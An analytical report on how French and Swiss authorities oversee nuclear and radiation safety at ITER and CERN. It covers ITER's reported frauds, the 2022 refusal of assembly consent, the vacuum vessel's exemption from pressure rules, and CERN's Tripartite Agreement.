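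Within weeks, in January 2026, ITER reported a second suspected fraud, a lifting plan that appeared to be forged. Inspectors came unannounced on 19 February. The plan was for equipment without a safety classification, but they wanted to know whether the same thing could have happened with safety-classified equipment. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 19 février 2026* (2026) also describes cooling system supports that a manufacturer had apparently made from an out-of-date drawing.

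To its credit, ITER reported both frauds itself, which suggests that staff are willing to tell the regulator bad news. It also shows how much the regulator, which visits five times a year, depends on ITER to find problems. If ITER's two internal inspectors are too few, the regulator will miss problems too.

### The overall judgement and reported events

In its annual report for 2025, the regulator concluded that ITER had not finished reorganising its safety and supervision work and needed to keep better records of activities that matter for safety. Its broadest criticism was that the effect of ITER's many technical changes "is not being adequately taken into account". In its regional review of July 2026, the regulator called safety satisfactory at several other nuclear sites, including the CEA's centre next door, but gave ITER only a set of priorities and no such rating.

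No event at ITER in 2025 appears to have reached level 1 on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7. The regulator's Marseille division recorded two level 1 events at nuclear installations that year, both in Occitanie, a different region from ITER's. This is weak evidence of how safe ITER will be, because it has no tritium yet, and for now the defect reports are more useful.

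### Who the regulator is

ASNR is an independent administrative authority, meaning it acts for the French state but does not report to a minister. Five commissioners lead it. Under the French environment code, the President of the Republic chooses three of them, including the chair, and the presidents of the National Assembly and the Sénat choose one each. They serve a single six-year term, so they cannot seek reappointment.

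The regulator has limited experience with fusion because ITER is the first fusion machine it has licensed. Much of its fusion expertise came from IRSN, which was a separate body until the two merged to form ASNR in January 2025. The government had tried to merge them in 2023 through an amendment to a nuclear bill, then gave up, but a parliamentary office revived the idea that July. ASNR's managers told parliament in May 2026 that combining the computer systems would take until the end of 2029, according to Public Sénat.

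Opponents saw the merger as a loss of independence. GSIEN, a group of scientists critical of the nuclear industry, warned in *ITER : l’illusion de la fusion industrielle* (2023) of a return to the SCSIN, an earlier state nuclear safety service. For ITER, the practical worry is openness. When the regulator decided on the slab in 2014, outsiders could read IRSN's opinion and compare it with the regulator's decision. The experts and the decision-makers now work for the same organisation, so a disagreement between them can more easily stay private. But the people who decide about ITER now have fusion specialists on their own staff.

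Funding is a more immediate problem. ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, told the same hearing that the budget plan would cut operating and investment funds by a quarter over three years, or about €30 million out of €135 million, excluding salaries. He linked stable funding directly to independence and said the savings would come from research. IRSN's work on dust explosions and vessel accidents was research of this kind, and ITER's new design raises further questions about dust.

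### Is it independent of the French state?

The French state wants ITER to succeed. It campaigned for the site, and the CEA wrote the first safety file. In 2005 the government created the post of ambassador and high representative for building ITER in France (Journal officiel de la République française, *Décret n° 2005-1438 du 21 novembre 2005*). Bernard Bigot led France's side of the project before he became ITER's Director-General in 2015. The same state appoints the regulator's commissioners and sets its budget.

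The regulator's decisions are less concerning than these ties, because they show that it does not simply approve whatever the government favours. It withheld consent for assembly in 2022, while Bigot was running ITER, and accepted a delay to a project that the French government had spent years promoting. It also publishes its criticisms and is still contesting ITER's neutron limit.

The other members might have the opposite worry, that France could use its regulator against them. The July 2026 review offers some reassurance, because in it the regulator also criticises the CEA, the French state's own operator, for missing safety deadlines and for gaps in its record-keeping, much as it criticises ITER.

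Outsiders can read the regulator's refusals and critical letters, but they cannot easily tell when it has accepted a weak argument, especially in a field where few people outside the project could recognise one. The regulator's research budget therefore matters to its independence as well as its competence, because without its own fusion experts it would have to rely on ITER's.

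## Why did the regulator withhold consent for ITER's assembly in 2022, and what followed?

The regulator withheld consent in January 2022 because ITER had not finished designing its machine and so could not show that the concrete slab beneath it would bear the weight. ITER could not start welding the reactor's vacuum vessel, but other work on the site continued. Four months later, ITER lowered the first piece of the vessel into place, then had to remove it because of manufacturing defects. These defects appear to have delayed the project far more than the regulator did. In 2026, ITER still did not have the consent.

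### The condition attached in 2014

The tokamak stands on a reinforced concrete slab 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and more than 1.5 metres thick, according to *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022). Gilles Perrier heads ITER's safety and quality department. In July 2014, when the regulator let ITER pour the part of the slab that supports the machine, ITER was still designing much of what would stand on it. The regulator therefore asked for a self-contained file on the strength of the supports, so that it could check the loads before ITER installed the equipment.

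This let construction continue without a final design, but once the concrete had set, the slab limited the machine's weight, and every later change had to stay within that limit. The regulator planned to make its check at the hold point for assembling the tokamak, using ITER's finished design.

On 1 February 2021, ITER asked the regulator, ASN, for consent to start assembly. ASN had one year to examine the file, according to its annual report for 2022. On 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline, ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, wrote to ITER's Director-General that ITER had not met the 2014 condition and that assembly could not begin.

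### The seven grounds

Three of Doroszczuk's seven grounds concerned radiation. ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum it was supposed to be designed for. ITER's radiological maps, which estimate radiation levels around the buildings, did not properly allow for the neutrons making materials more radioactive over time. ASN also wanted cautious estimates of the doses to people working in rooms next to the nuclear buildings. ITER had not finished designing the shielding that would protect workers and the public.

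The regulator was also concerned that ITER had reported large uncertainties in the source term, the amount of radioactive material an accident could release. The source term affects the danger from dust in the vessel, the design of the systems that contain radioactive air and remove tritium from it, and the amount of waste. Doroszczuk called the material "fission products", but ITER has no fission fuel, so he presumably meant dust and other matter that neutrons had made radioactive.

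Two grounds concerned the computer model that ITER used to predict how the building would behave. The model left out the weight of recent and future design changes, as well as known damage, such as the gaps between the slab and some of its earthquake pads. It also left out certain loads, including an extreme earthquake of the kind that French nuclear operators have had to consider since the Fukushima accident of 2011, and the combined heat and excess pressure that would follow if the machine released all its helium.

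Finally, the first two sectors of the vacuum vessel to reach the site had the wrong dimensions. The regulator could not be sure that ITER's planned methods for welding such sectors together and checking the welds would work.

Apart from the misfitting sectors, all these problems affect how much weight the slab must carry. If corrected maps showed too high a dose in a room where people work, ITER would need more shielding there, and shielding is heavy. New equipment to deal with dust would add weight too. The slab would have to carry all of it, even during an earthquake, and ITER could no longer thicken the slab. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear* (2022) put the capacity of the earthquake-resistant foundation at 140,000 tons and reported that the regulator feared extra shielding could push the load above that.

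Doroszczuk foresaw that ITER might be unable to both limit workers' doses and keep the building strong enough. In that case, he wrote, ITER should propose a solution and explain how it would affect the running of the machine. This could mean fewer or weaker experiments, or rooms that nobody may enter while the machine is running. He asked ITER to review the design thoroughly, preferably with outside contributors, before it applied again with a new file containing the final design and complete demonstrations.

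### What ITER told the public

Perrier's article, published on 28 February 2022, covered the slab, the radiological maps and the vessel welds. He wrote that ITER needed to do more modelling to confirm that the slab would be safe under extreme conditions, and that it had to give the regulator "complementary explanation" of the maps. He described the misfits between the vessel sectors as limited and said that they required adjustments to the robotic welding procedure.

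He did not mention the excess neutrons, the unfinished shielding or the uncertain source term, although the weight on the slab might still change because of them. Readers of the article would have thought that ITER had a finished design and needed to model it better, but Doroszczuk had told ITER that the design was unfinished and might have to change.

The article also made the task sound small. Perrier said the regulator had asked for "some further clarifications" and aimed to provide the key answers in the second quarter of 2022. ITER needed years, and sent the regulator a new file on radiation protection and the tokamak's supports only in 2023 or later, according to *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, a 2025 paper by Barabaschi, ITER's current Director-General.

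Alain Bécoulet, then head of engineering at ITER, told Physics Today that ITER had been too scrupulous. He said the regulator had wanted upper limits with safety margins, but ITER had supplied a highly detailed three-dimensional model of the radiation, and the details kept changing as the design progressed. "We are trapped by giving too many details," he said. That may well explain the problem with the radiation maps, but it does not explain why ITER planned for more neutrons than the design allowed, or why it left a defect it had already found out of its building model.

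### Did the regulator halt the project?

Physics Today reported that the regulator had "ordered a halt" to the assembly of the vessel. World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* reported that the regulator ordered ITER to postpone the start, which is closer to what happened. ITER had never had permission for this step, and the regulator declined to give it. The regulator did not use its power under the Headquarters Agreement to impose protective measures, and ITER went on constructing buildings, receiving components and preparing vessel sectors in its assembly hall.

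The regulator and ITER described the forbidden step differently, however. Doroszczuk wrote that ITER could not begin assembling the tokamak. Perrier wrote that ITER could not weld the first two vessel sectors together, so by his account it could still lower them into the pit. In May 2022 ITER lowered a sector module (one vessel sector, its thermal shield and two of the large magnets that surround the vessel). ASN recorded this in its 2022 annual report without calling it a breach.

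Doroszczuk had also urged ITER to do nothing hard to reverse with the misfitting sectors, one of which was in the module. ITER later removed the module, so the move was technically reversible, but it had intended to leave the module in the pit and correct the sector's edges there, where repair crews would have had less room to work. ITER complied with the literal terms of the refusal but risked going against the advice that came with it.

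### Why ITER removed the module

The main reason was cracked pipes, which the regulator had not mentioned in January. About 23 kilometres of pipe carry coolant along the thermal shields, the silver-coated panels that help keep the magnets at minus 269 degrees Celsius. According to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* (2022), a helium test in November 2021 revealed a leak in a shield component delivered the year before. Bending the pipes and welding them to the panels had left stresses in the metal, and chlorine residues had attacked it, causing cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep.

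A leak inside the finished machine would be extremely hard to reach. Pietro Barabaschi, who became Director-General in 2022 after Bigot died in May, said in November that ITER had to assume the other panels could have the same problem. ITER could not repair the panels of the installed module in the pit, so it had to lift the module out and take it apart. This meant the misfitting sector would also be repaired outside the pit.

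The manufacturers made each vessel sector by welding four segments together, which distorted the outer shell beyond the permitted limits, including at the bevels, the shaped edges where one sector joins the next. Because of this distortion, the automated welding tools might not have been able to reach the joints between sectors or work properly. *Physics Today* blamed damage during shipping from South Korea, but the welding explanation, from ITER Organization's *Rapport d’information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), is more convincing because it accounts for the same kind of defect in at least four sectors.

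The regulator had identified the misfits before ITER lowered the module. In its 2022 inspections, it found "a lack of safety culture" in ITER's handling of some manufacturing defects, and it gave the vessel sectors as an example. It also reminded ITER to provide information promptly and in full. ITER found the cracked pipes through its own tests, but it still lowered the module six months after the first leak.

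### What caused the delay?

ITER was already late when the regulator wrote its letter. Its official schedule set first plasma for 2025. On 28 February 2022, a European Commission official told a committee of the European Parliament that construction would finish at least 17 months behind schedule, not counting any delay from the withheld consent. He blamed slow manufacturing of one-of-a-kind components and shortfalls in several members' contributions. Bécoulet estimated that the pandemic alone had caused a delay of about 20 months.

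ITER's Bécoulet expected the regulator to approve assembly by early autumn and work to resume in November, a couple of months late, without affecting the completion date. In November, however, ITER announced the cracked pipes and the plan to remove the module. It warned that the consequences for schedule and cost "will not be insignificant". Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022) lists the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the component repairs as reasons for a new schedule, but not the withheld consent.

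Even with the regulator's consent, ITER could not have welded the sectors in 2023, because their edges were the wrong shape and their thermal shields had to be removed for repair. There is little evidence that the regulator's refusal saved ITER from welding defective parts together. In February 2022 the second module was still months from completion, and ITER might have recognised the extent of the cracking before it was ready to weld.

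Nobody has published a figure for what the refusal cost, and ITER has no agreed total price because its members account for their contributions differently. In 2017 the EU estimated its own share at €18.1 billion for the years to 2035. Members of the French Assemblée nationale who oppose the project have put its cost at €25 billion, up from an original €6.6 billion, and cited eight more years of delay. They gave these figures while arguing over legislation, and the figures do not separate the effects of regulation from those of defects, the pandemic or over-optimistic planning.

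### New management and repairs

Barabaschi reorganised the project in 2023, restructured the assembly contracts and set out to repair relations with the regulator. In slides from an industry meeting, Agence ITER France's *Plénière d'ouverture* (2026), an ITER manager lists restored trust with the regulator among the project's achievements. However, in its annual report for 2025, the regulator was still criticising ITER's supervision and its handling of design changes.

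The repairs took three years. Welders built up metal on the misshapen edges of the vessel sectors, then machined it to the right profile with custom portable milling tools. The thermal shields needed new pipes because there was no practical way to remove the cracks from the old ones. An Indian contractor stripped off about 11 kilometres of pipe and a tonne of silver coating to remove the chlorine, fitted new pipes and polished the panels so that they would still reflect heat. The contractor finished in July 2026, and the last sector to need its edges repaired on site was ready on 2 September, according to ITER Organization's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026).

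Assembly resumed in September 2024. ITER took 18 months to prepare a module for the pit in 2021 and about seven months by 2025. The ninth and last vessel sector reached the site on 2 October 2026, and ITER expects to lower the final module in mid-2027, according to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026).

### Baseline 2024 and the safety case in stages

The new plan, called Baseline 2024, went to the ITER Council in June 2024. It moves the first use of deuterium-tritium fuel from 2035 to 2039, and sets 2044 as the target for ITER's main scientific goal, a plasma that gives out ten times the power used to heat it. The Council endorsed the overall approach. It also approved costs to the end of 2028, subject to agreement from the members' governments.

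Under Baseline 2024, ITER would begin with a research phase using hydrogen and deuterium, and would reach full magnetic energy in 2036, before it began using tritium. During this phase the vessel would have a temporary inner wall without water cooling, so a plasma striking it could not cause a water leak. Operators would learn how much dust the plasma produces, how much fuel the walls retain and how reliable the equipment is before any large quantity of tritium arrived.

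Partly in response to the 2022 refusal, ITER proposes to build its safety case in stages that follow the same steps, with hold points along the way. Doroszczuk had objected that ITER did not know its source term, and Barabaschi replies in effect that ITER can learn it only by running the machine. He describes a stepwise demonstration as the most feasible approach, given the uncertainties about dust, activated corrosion products and tritium.

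That argument is sound for the dust, because ITER can learn about plasma in stages. It is weaker for the slab, which has to support the complete machine from the start and cannot be strengthened in stages. The regulator could therefore reasonably accept provisional estimates of dust while still insisting on a firm upper limit for weight.

Baseline 2024 also replaces beryllium with tungsten on the vessel's inner wall, partly because beryllium is toxic. Two former ITER beryllium experts, Robert Winkel and Kathryn Creek, told Physics Today in 2022 that managers had ignored or tried to soften their recommendations. Creek said that France's limit on beryllium in workplace air was ten times the EU and US standard. Bécoulet replied that ITER would seal beryllium in as thoroughly as radioactive material. If Creek was right about the French limit, ITER could have complied with French law and still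 protected its workers less well than some of its members would require at home.

### Has the regulator now given its consent?

In documents issued in 2026, including its annual report for 2025, ASNR still treats the consent as outstanding. On 14 April 2026 it gave ITER twelve months to add new information about the vessel to its answers under the hold point, which would make little sense if it had already consented. ITER needed two files for the application. It has submitted the one on radiation protection and supports and intended to submit the one on the vessel during 2026, but it is unclear whether it has. In September ITER was only starting to prepare for welding.

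ITER has meanwhile changed the order of work, which postpones the regulator's decision. In 2022 it planned to weld two sectors together while still preparing the others. It now plans to place all nine in the pit and weld them at the same time, so it will not need the regulator's consent until the last module is in, around mid-2027.

This makes engineering sense because crews can adjust the position of every sector before fixing any of them. It also means ITER will be much further along when the regulator has to decide. ITER finished connecting the magnets of two neighbouring modules in December 2025, and it has already hired Westinghouse to assemble the vessel under a $180 million contract, according to Nuclear News. The 2022 refusal affected one module that ITER had not yet lowered, whereas a refusal in 2027 could leave nine modules sitting in the pit, some of them already joined by their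 magnets.

### Did pressure rules suit the vacuum vessel?

ITER also persuaded the regulator to change the rules for the vessel. Since 2009 the vessel had been classed in France as nuclear pressure equipment, a category for parts that hold fluid under pressure and contain radioactive material. The category reflects experience with fission reactors, where the main danger is that hot, pressurised water will burst a vessel or pipe. In March 2025 ITER asked the French environment ministry to remove the vessel from this category. The ministry passed the request to the regulator, which agreed in ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) after a two-week public consultation.

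French law exempts casings and machinery, such as engines, turbines and pumps, if pressure is not a significant factor in their design. ITER argues that the vessel qualifies, based partly on how it works. The vessel has two steel walls, 40 to 60 millimetres thick and 400 millimetres apart, with steel plates and water between them to stop neutrons. The water is at about 11 bar while the machine runs and reaches 18 bar when ITER heats the vessel to drive out impurities.

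The largest forces are electromagnetic. If the operators lose vertical control of the plasma, it drifts towards the wall and sends electric currents through the steel, and the magnetic field then pushes hard on the parts that carry them. In ITER's formal request, *Exclusion de la Chambre à Vide d'ITER*, Martinez (2025) calculated that the worst such event would deform the vessel 4.43 times as much as the highest water pressure and 14.86 times as much as the pressure in normal running, after allowing for the different safety limits on routine and exceptional events. According to Martinez, the walls would need to be just as thick without water between them, and by themselves they could withstand almost 49 bar.

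The pressure rules also suited ITER poorly in practice. They are used in fission equipment to stop a steady pressure from bursting a vessel, whereas ITER's vessel has to survive brief, violent magnetic forces. In ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026), Barabaschi connects the ruling to guidelines on the largest defect a weld may contain. A limit designed for the wrong kind of load could force ITER to cut out and redo safe welds.

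Other countries have also moved away from applying fission rules to fusion. In Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026), a British official says his country's approach, which treats fusion machines like other non-nuclear users of radioactive material, is proportionate to the hazard. France has made a much smaller change, and ITER remains a basic nuclear installation that needs the same licences as before.

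### Was the ruling a concession?

The regulator's experts gave a less favourable assessment than ITER. In ASNR's *Avis d’expertise n° 2025-00128 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025), they pointed out that ITER had compared the water pressure with an exceptional plasma event, although its own guide to exemptions calls for a comparison under normal operating conditions. When ITER used a milder event that it expects during normal operation, the ratio fell from 4.43 to 2.7.

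The experts then asked for stresses across the vessel, because the greatest deformations affected only small areas. At the weak points, the milder plasma event produced stresses of up to 100 megapascals, and the maximum water pressure produced about 50. In the ordinary parts of the wall, the plasma event produced 50 megapascals and the water pressure 20. The electromagnetic load was only 2 to 2.5 times as large as the pressure load. The experts also noted that the force of the worst plasma event was equivalent to a pressure of about 13 bar, similar to the water pressure. They thought the pressure rules could arguably apply if they were meant to prevent the vessel from bursting under all the forces acting on it together.

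The experts did not recommend for or against the exemption. But the commissioners wrote that ITER's file and the experts' opinion showed the pressure forces were small compared with the electromagnetic ones. That overstates what the experts found, because a load half the size of the largest is not small.

ITER had also helped its case by changing the conditions. In 2024 an internal committee cut the baking pressure to 18 bar, the figure Martinez used in his calculation. A higher pressure would have given a lower ratio. ITER had good reasons besides engineering to want the exemption. In ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), the members welcome the ruling for saving time and money, and Barabaschi had made the issue a priority soon after taking office. Martinez wrote that ITER should never have proposed the 2009 classification, a view that suited ITER because it had already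 built most of the vessel under that classification.

On balance the exemption is defensible, though the commissioners' stated reason is weak. The legal question is whether pressure significantly shaped the design. ITER claims it would need the same walls even without any water, which addresses that question more directly than a ratio of loads does, and the experts did not dispute this claim in their opinion. The regulator also deserves credit for publishing the opinion, even after the merger with IRSN, so that anyone can see where its experts and commissioners disagree.

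### What the regulator still controls

The vessel remains equipment important for safety because it forms the first barrier around the tritium. The regulator replaced the pressure rules with its own conditions. Within twelve months ITER must list the safety requirements for each part of the vessel, using recognised codes or standards, and include the list in its file for the hold point. It must also explain how it will manage the change from one set of rules to another, and analyse whether the lower baking pressure and temperature affect its safety objectives.

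An outside body accredited to inspect nuclear pressure equipment must check manufacturing, installation and repairs. ITER appoints this body and decides what it checks and how often, so the inspectors' independence depends partly on terms set by ITER. ITER must also propose a limit on defects in the welds between the sectors that reflects current technical practice and is strict enough to prevent a sudden rupture.

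Much of the vessel will be inaccessible once the machine is complete, so at least a year before the first experiments ITER must submit a programme for monitoring it. The programme may use accessible "witness" zones to indicate the condition of parts that cannot be inspected. Agence ITER France's slides describe defending this programme to the regulator as the next challenge. ITER had two months to contest any of these conditions before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

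The exemption covers only the vessel. Nine days after the ruling, inspectors arrived unannounced and examined a valve in the tokamak's cooling system, which is still nuclear pressure equipment. The same person was listed as the checker in one record and as the operator in another, and the checker had signed the test report several days after the operator. Several batches of valves had similar problems. The regulator judged the work broadly satisfactory but asked ITER to show who had really checked the tests (ASNR, *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 23 avril 2026*, 2026).

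Such checks will matter more when ITER starts welding the vessel. ITER's list of requirements is due by about April 2027, and the last module should be in the pit a few months later. The regulator may therefore have to judge ITER's limit on weld defects, and the strength of the slab, just as the welders are ready to begin.

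## How is radiation safety overseen at CERN, which writes its own rules?

French inspectors apply French law at ITER, whereas at CERN the French and Swiss authorities examine rules that CERN has written for itself. They can refuse to certify a rule or to approve CERN's method of estimating radiation doses, and they control the radioactive material that enters or leaves the site. However, they have no right to hold back a new accelerator until they are satisfied, and their agreement with CERN mentions no way of stopping an accelerator other than asking CERN to do so. Even so, CERN's workers and neighbours have received very low doses.

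### Two regimes for one machine

Until 2011, three agreements covered radiation at CERN. France signed one on radiation protection in 1972 and another in 2000 on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) and the Super Proton Synchrotron, the smaller ring that feeds particles into the LHC. Switzerland signed one on radiation protection in 1993.

The split suited the site badly, since the LHC's beams cross the border on every lap, and equipment, staff and waste move between the two parts. Enrico Cennini, who handled CERN's relations with the host states on safety, said in *Radiation protection and radiation safety*, a 2010 article for CERN staff, that CERN had seen the need for a single framework several years earlier. CERN complained that the site was hard to run, not that it was dangerous. When CERN and the French regulator announced the new agreement, neither attributed any accident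 to the old agreements.

The border is also one of CERN's reasons for writing its own rules. CERN (1999), a document on workplace safety, gives three others: no regulations covered some of its work, some of the work was done nowhere else, and CERN wanted to stay neutral when firms from its member states competed for contracts. The document commits CERN, as a general rule, to a level of safety no lower than that of the host states, whose law applies wherever CERN's rules have a gap. But CERN itself decides which regulations are the most advanced, and it adopts those "even if they are not the most stringent".

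### Licensing the LHC

The French regulator examined the LHC under the 2000 agreement, before the machine started up. Roy (2007) describes the procedure. The regulator asked IRSN to analyse an 832-page safety report, 135 pages of operating rules, a waste study and an emergency plan. These covered radiation, waste and accidents. Physicists elsewhere considered whether the collisions themselves might be dangerous. IRSN and CERN met regularly for more than two years, in Paris and at CERN, and exchanged about 300 pages of faxes. IRSN then delivered its report at a meeting where CERN could contest it.

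IRSN made no formal recommendations, which Roy called a first. He said that the two sides had agreed on all the major points, and wondered whether CERN had given too much too easily. The file may have been excellent from the start, or the experts may have settled their objections during the review. The second seems more likely, since the review involved two years of questions and answers.

It was unclear what kind of relationship the 2000 agreement created between CERN and France. Roy presented them as equal partners, but conceded that the agreement's wording contradicted him. A timeline in *Radiation Protection at CERN* (Widorski, 2019) even calls it the "INB convention", after a French class of nuclear installation that does not include CERN. The Swiss authorities followed the process closely but had no formal part in it. French inspectors later checked CERN against the safety report and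 operating rules that CERN had written.

Roy advised international organisations never to agree to follow a national licensing scheme. He complained that colleagues still asked too often about the requirements for an INB. ITER's members had accepted such a scheme in their founding treaty the year before.

### The Tripartite Agreement

The French regulator and the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health negotiated the replacement agreement directly with CERN. CERN's Council had to approve it by a two-thirds majority of the member states, and France submitted it to the European Commission under the Euratom treaty. The three parties signed it in Geneva on 15 November 2010, and it took effect on 16 September 2011.

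The English version that CERN put to its Council in September 2010 was a draft. The authentic text is the French *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2011). The two match in substance on start-up, visits, suspension and arbitration. One small difference is that the signed text refers to relevant "acts" of the European Union, where the draft used the narrower term "directives".

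ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) describes the agreement as the first common legal basis for the two countries' control of CERN. The agreement covers nuclear safety and radiation protection at all of CERN's installations, including future ones.

The agreement aims to ensure that CERN applies "best practice" wherever it uses ionising radiation, but it does not define the term. CERN must take into account French and Swiss law, European law and international standards, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a weaker duty than obeying them, and CERN may depart from a French rule if it protects people equally well in another way. However, best practice can be stricter than the legal minimum, and it changes as practice improves without anyone amending the agreement.

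### Certification

The host states influence CERN's rules mainly through certification, their written finding that a rule is equivalent to national ones. CERN must submit its radiation rules, any substantial change to them, its waste study, its emergency plan and the safety file for each installation.

When the authorities judge equivalence, they must take account of CERN's operating needs and the protection of its interests. This is an odd instruction for a safety regulator, which usually leaves the operator to argue for its own interests. It does not oblige the authorities to certify a weak rule, but it gives CERN an argument that an ordinary company would not have.

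The agreement sets no deadline for certifying a rule. It also does not settle what happens if one country certifies a rule and the other refuses, even though each compares the rule with its own national law.

The host states have less control over later changes. If France or Switzerland tightens its law, its authority must tell CERN, but the agreement does not cancel the certification of a CERN rule that no longer meets the new law. ITER, by contrast, must follow changes in French safety law whether or not it agrees with them.

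CERN has practical reasons to keep up with Swiss rules. In 2016 its radiation protection staff were preparing for a new Swiss ordinance that would lower the level below which regulators no longer count material as radioactive. According to Forkel-Wirth and colleagues, the level for cobalt-60, a common product of irradiated steel, was due to fall from 1 becquerel per gram to 0.1. CERN could hardly keep the old level, because some of its waste goes to Switzerland and is subject to Swiss rules there. Widorski writes that the designers of the LHC had anticipated this by using the most restrictive international recommendations twenty years earlier, many of which entered Swiss law in 2018. The change was still a burden, because quick measurements often cannot detect such low levels and CERN had to back them up with software that calculates what radioactivity a piece of equipment should contain.

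### How the authorities examine a method

CERN must estimate radiation doses to workers and the public using methods that the authorities have approved. In September 2022 the French regulator asked IRSN to review CERN's method for stray radiation, which escapes through the shielding while beams are running. IRSN had already reviewed the method for releases into air and rivers in 2021. Its review of the stray radiation method, IRSN (2024), came nearly eighteen months after the request.

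For a new installation, CERN simulates how the beam's particles strike the equipment and how much radiation escapes. Once the installation is running, CERN compares the simulation's results with readings from its monitoring stations. After a minor change, CERN scales the earlier result instead of repeating the simulation.

To estimate the dose that the whole site gives its neighbours, CERN starts from measurements at monitoring stations. Each station has one detector for photons and charged particles and another for neutrons. CERN adds the readings, subtracts the natural background and works out the dose to nearly 80 groups of neighbours, in three age groups. It assumes that they are always present and that buildings do not shield them. If the reading at a nearby station corresponds to less than 10 microsieverts a year, CERN assigns the whole dose to the group. This is cautious, because the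 stations stand just inside the fence and the neighbours live outside it. Above 10 microsieverts, CERN uses simulations to correct for distance.

IRSN found the method satisfactory but wanted CERN to include people who live nearby and may regularly walk or run along the edge of the site. The dose rate there, far from any house, could be higher than at home.

Walkers and joggers are unlikely to receive a dangerous dose, but an outsider is more likely than the operator to notice this kind of omission. The review was also limited because IRSN based it on CERN's documents and explanations. IRSN described the underlying calculations as very complex, requiring sophisticated software and advanced skills. The comparison with actual readings is the most useful safeguard because it does not depend on anyone accepting the simulation.

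CERN's *Ionising radiation*, part of its environmental reporting, says that the host states reviewed and endorsed CERN's dose models in April 2023. IRSN gave its opinion eleven months later. The endorsement may have covered only releases into air and water. If it also covered stray radiation, the French regulator approved the method before its own experts at IRSN had reported.

### From impact study to definitive safety file

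Annex 2 of the agreement lists the documents CERN must provide for a new installation. If CERN decides to build an underground hall where a beam will strike a metal target, for example, it sends France and Switzerland an impact study and a preliminary safety file at the design stage. The authorities and their technical advisers examine these, then discuss them at a tripartite meeting, where they can make observations and requests. CERN must respond, but it can refuse a request if it gives reasons.

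Before the hall starts operating, CERN must send a safety file and operating rules. It must also update the site-wide waste study and emergency plan, though the annex gives no date for this. CERN presents the documents for certification, and the authorities can comment again. After start-up, once it has answered the authorities' observations and requests, CERN sends a definitive safety file and updated operating rules.

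The annex requires CERN to send the authorities the safety file before start-up, but it does not require CERN to wait for certification or set a minimum period for the authorities to read the file. CERN could therefore switch on the beam the day after sending the file without breaking any express term. At ITER, by contrast, work must stop at the regulator's hold points until the regulator consents.

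On balance, the agreement does not give the authorities a veto, though a host state could argue that it has an implied one. CERN must guarantee safety in accordance with the agreement's procedures, which include certification, and all three parties must act in good faith. Starting the beam after a clear refusal to certify the safety file would be hard to reconcile with either duty. But the annex provides for the definitive file only after start-up, so its drafters evidently accepted that an installation could run while the authorities still had questions. The LHC had a similar timetable under the 2000 agreement, with a provisional report on the machine as built and a final one due by 2013.

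There is a technical case for this order, since a final safety file describes the machine as it actually operates and CERN can measure stray radiation only when beams are running. But that does not explain why the authorities should lack the power to stop a machine whose earlier file failed to convince them.

CERN must also update the safety file before making a change that significantly affects safety. The agreement does not specify who decides whether an effect is significant. Before dismantling an installation, CERN must provide another impact study and a preliminary safety file for the work.

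### Where the host states do decide

The authorities have stronger powers over radioactive material that enters or leaves CERN's site. CERN needs a permit under national law to import or export it, and France and Switzerland each take account of permits issued by the other. Transport by public road between CERN's sites must follow European rules on dangerous goods, with the exemptions those rules allow. Within its own site, CERN can move radioactive material freely and is solely responsible for doing so.

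Waste gives the hosts the most leverage, because CERN depends on them to take it. According to Widorski, CERN was producing about 400 cubic metres of radioactive waste a year in 2019 and had 7,000 in storage, more than seventeen years' output. All three parties must approve the disposal route for each type of waste. They aim to divide the waste fairly by quantity, radioactivity and toxicity, and to choose the route that is best technically and economically, regardless of which country the waste was produced in.

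Under this system, CERN sent Switzerland 421 tonnes of equipment from the LHC's predecessor, the Large Electron-Positron collider. The equipment qualified for release under Swiss rules, which France accepted. CERN can choose the more convenient national rule only if both countries approve, and it must share the waste fairly between them, so it can't send everything to one.

The authorities also accredit the CERN service that measures each worker's dose. The service reports the results to both countries' national registers, so the host states have their own copy of CERN's dose records.

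### Visits and reported events

The three parties must meet at least twice a year, and any of them can call an extra meeting. Working groups prepare the main meetings, and a commissioner and a deputy director of the French regulator attend them, along with the head of the Swiss radiation protection division. CERN provides the secretariat and drafts the minutes, which become the formal record of the parties' decisions once approved.

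The authorities can visit the site, but CERN has to agree to the dates and subjects in advance. The English draft allows additional visits "if circumstances so dictate", though it is unclear who decides whether they do. The agreement does not provide for unannounced visits. Under the 1999 arrangements for contractors' workplace safety, French and Swiss inspectors normally came on their own initiative, so they could choose when to visit more freely than radiation inspectors can.

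The two authorities usually make two joint visits a year, fewer than the five inspections ITER receives. According to ASN, the 2020 visits followed up earlier ones and checked the security of radioactive sources, the 2023 visits dealt with high-activity sources and transport, and the 2024 visits covered worker protection and periodic tests. In 2025 the inspectors looked at the access systems for areas with a radiation risk and at emergency management, including an exercise, according to ASNR. The regulator described CERN's practices as satisfactory in 2020, 2024 and 2025.

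These verdicts deserve some weight, since the 2020 follow-up shows that the authorities return to earlier findings. But an organisation that knows the date and subject of a visit can prepare for it. After each visit the authorities must send CERN a letter, and CERN must answer any requests in it, but the agreement does not require anyone to publish the letter. It also does not provide for a public inquiry like the one held for ITER. CERN has to send its impact study to the two governments but does not have to send it to people living nearby.

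CERN must declare significant events to the French and Swiss authorities without delay, using the international scale for nuclear events. The three parties decide together how to classify them. The French regulator's accounts of 2024 and 2025 mention no declared events or disputes, but each account is a single paragraph, so this is weak evidence that there were none.

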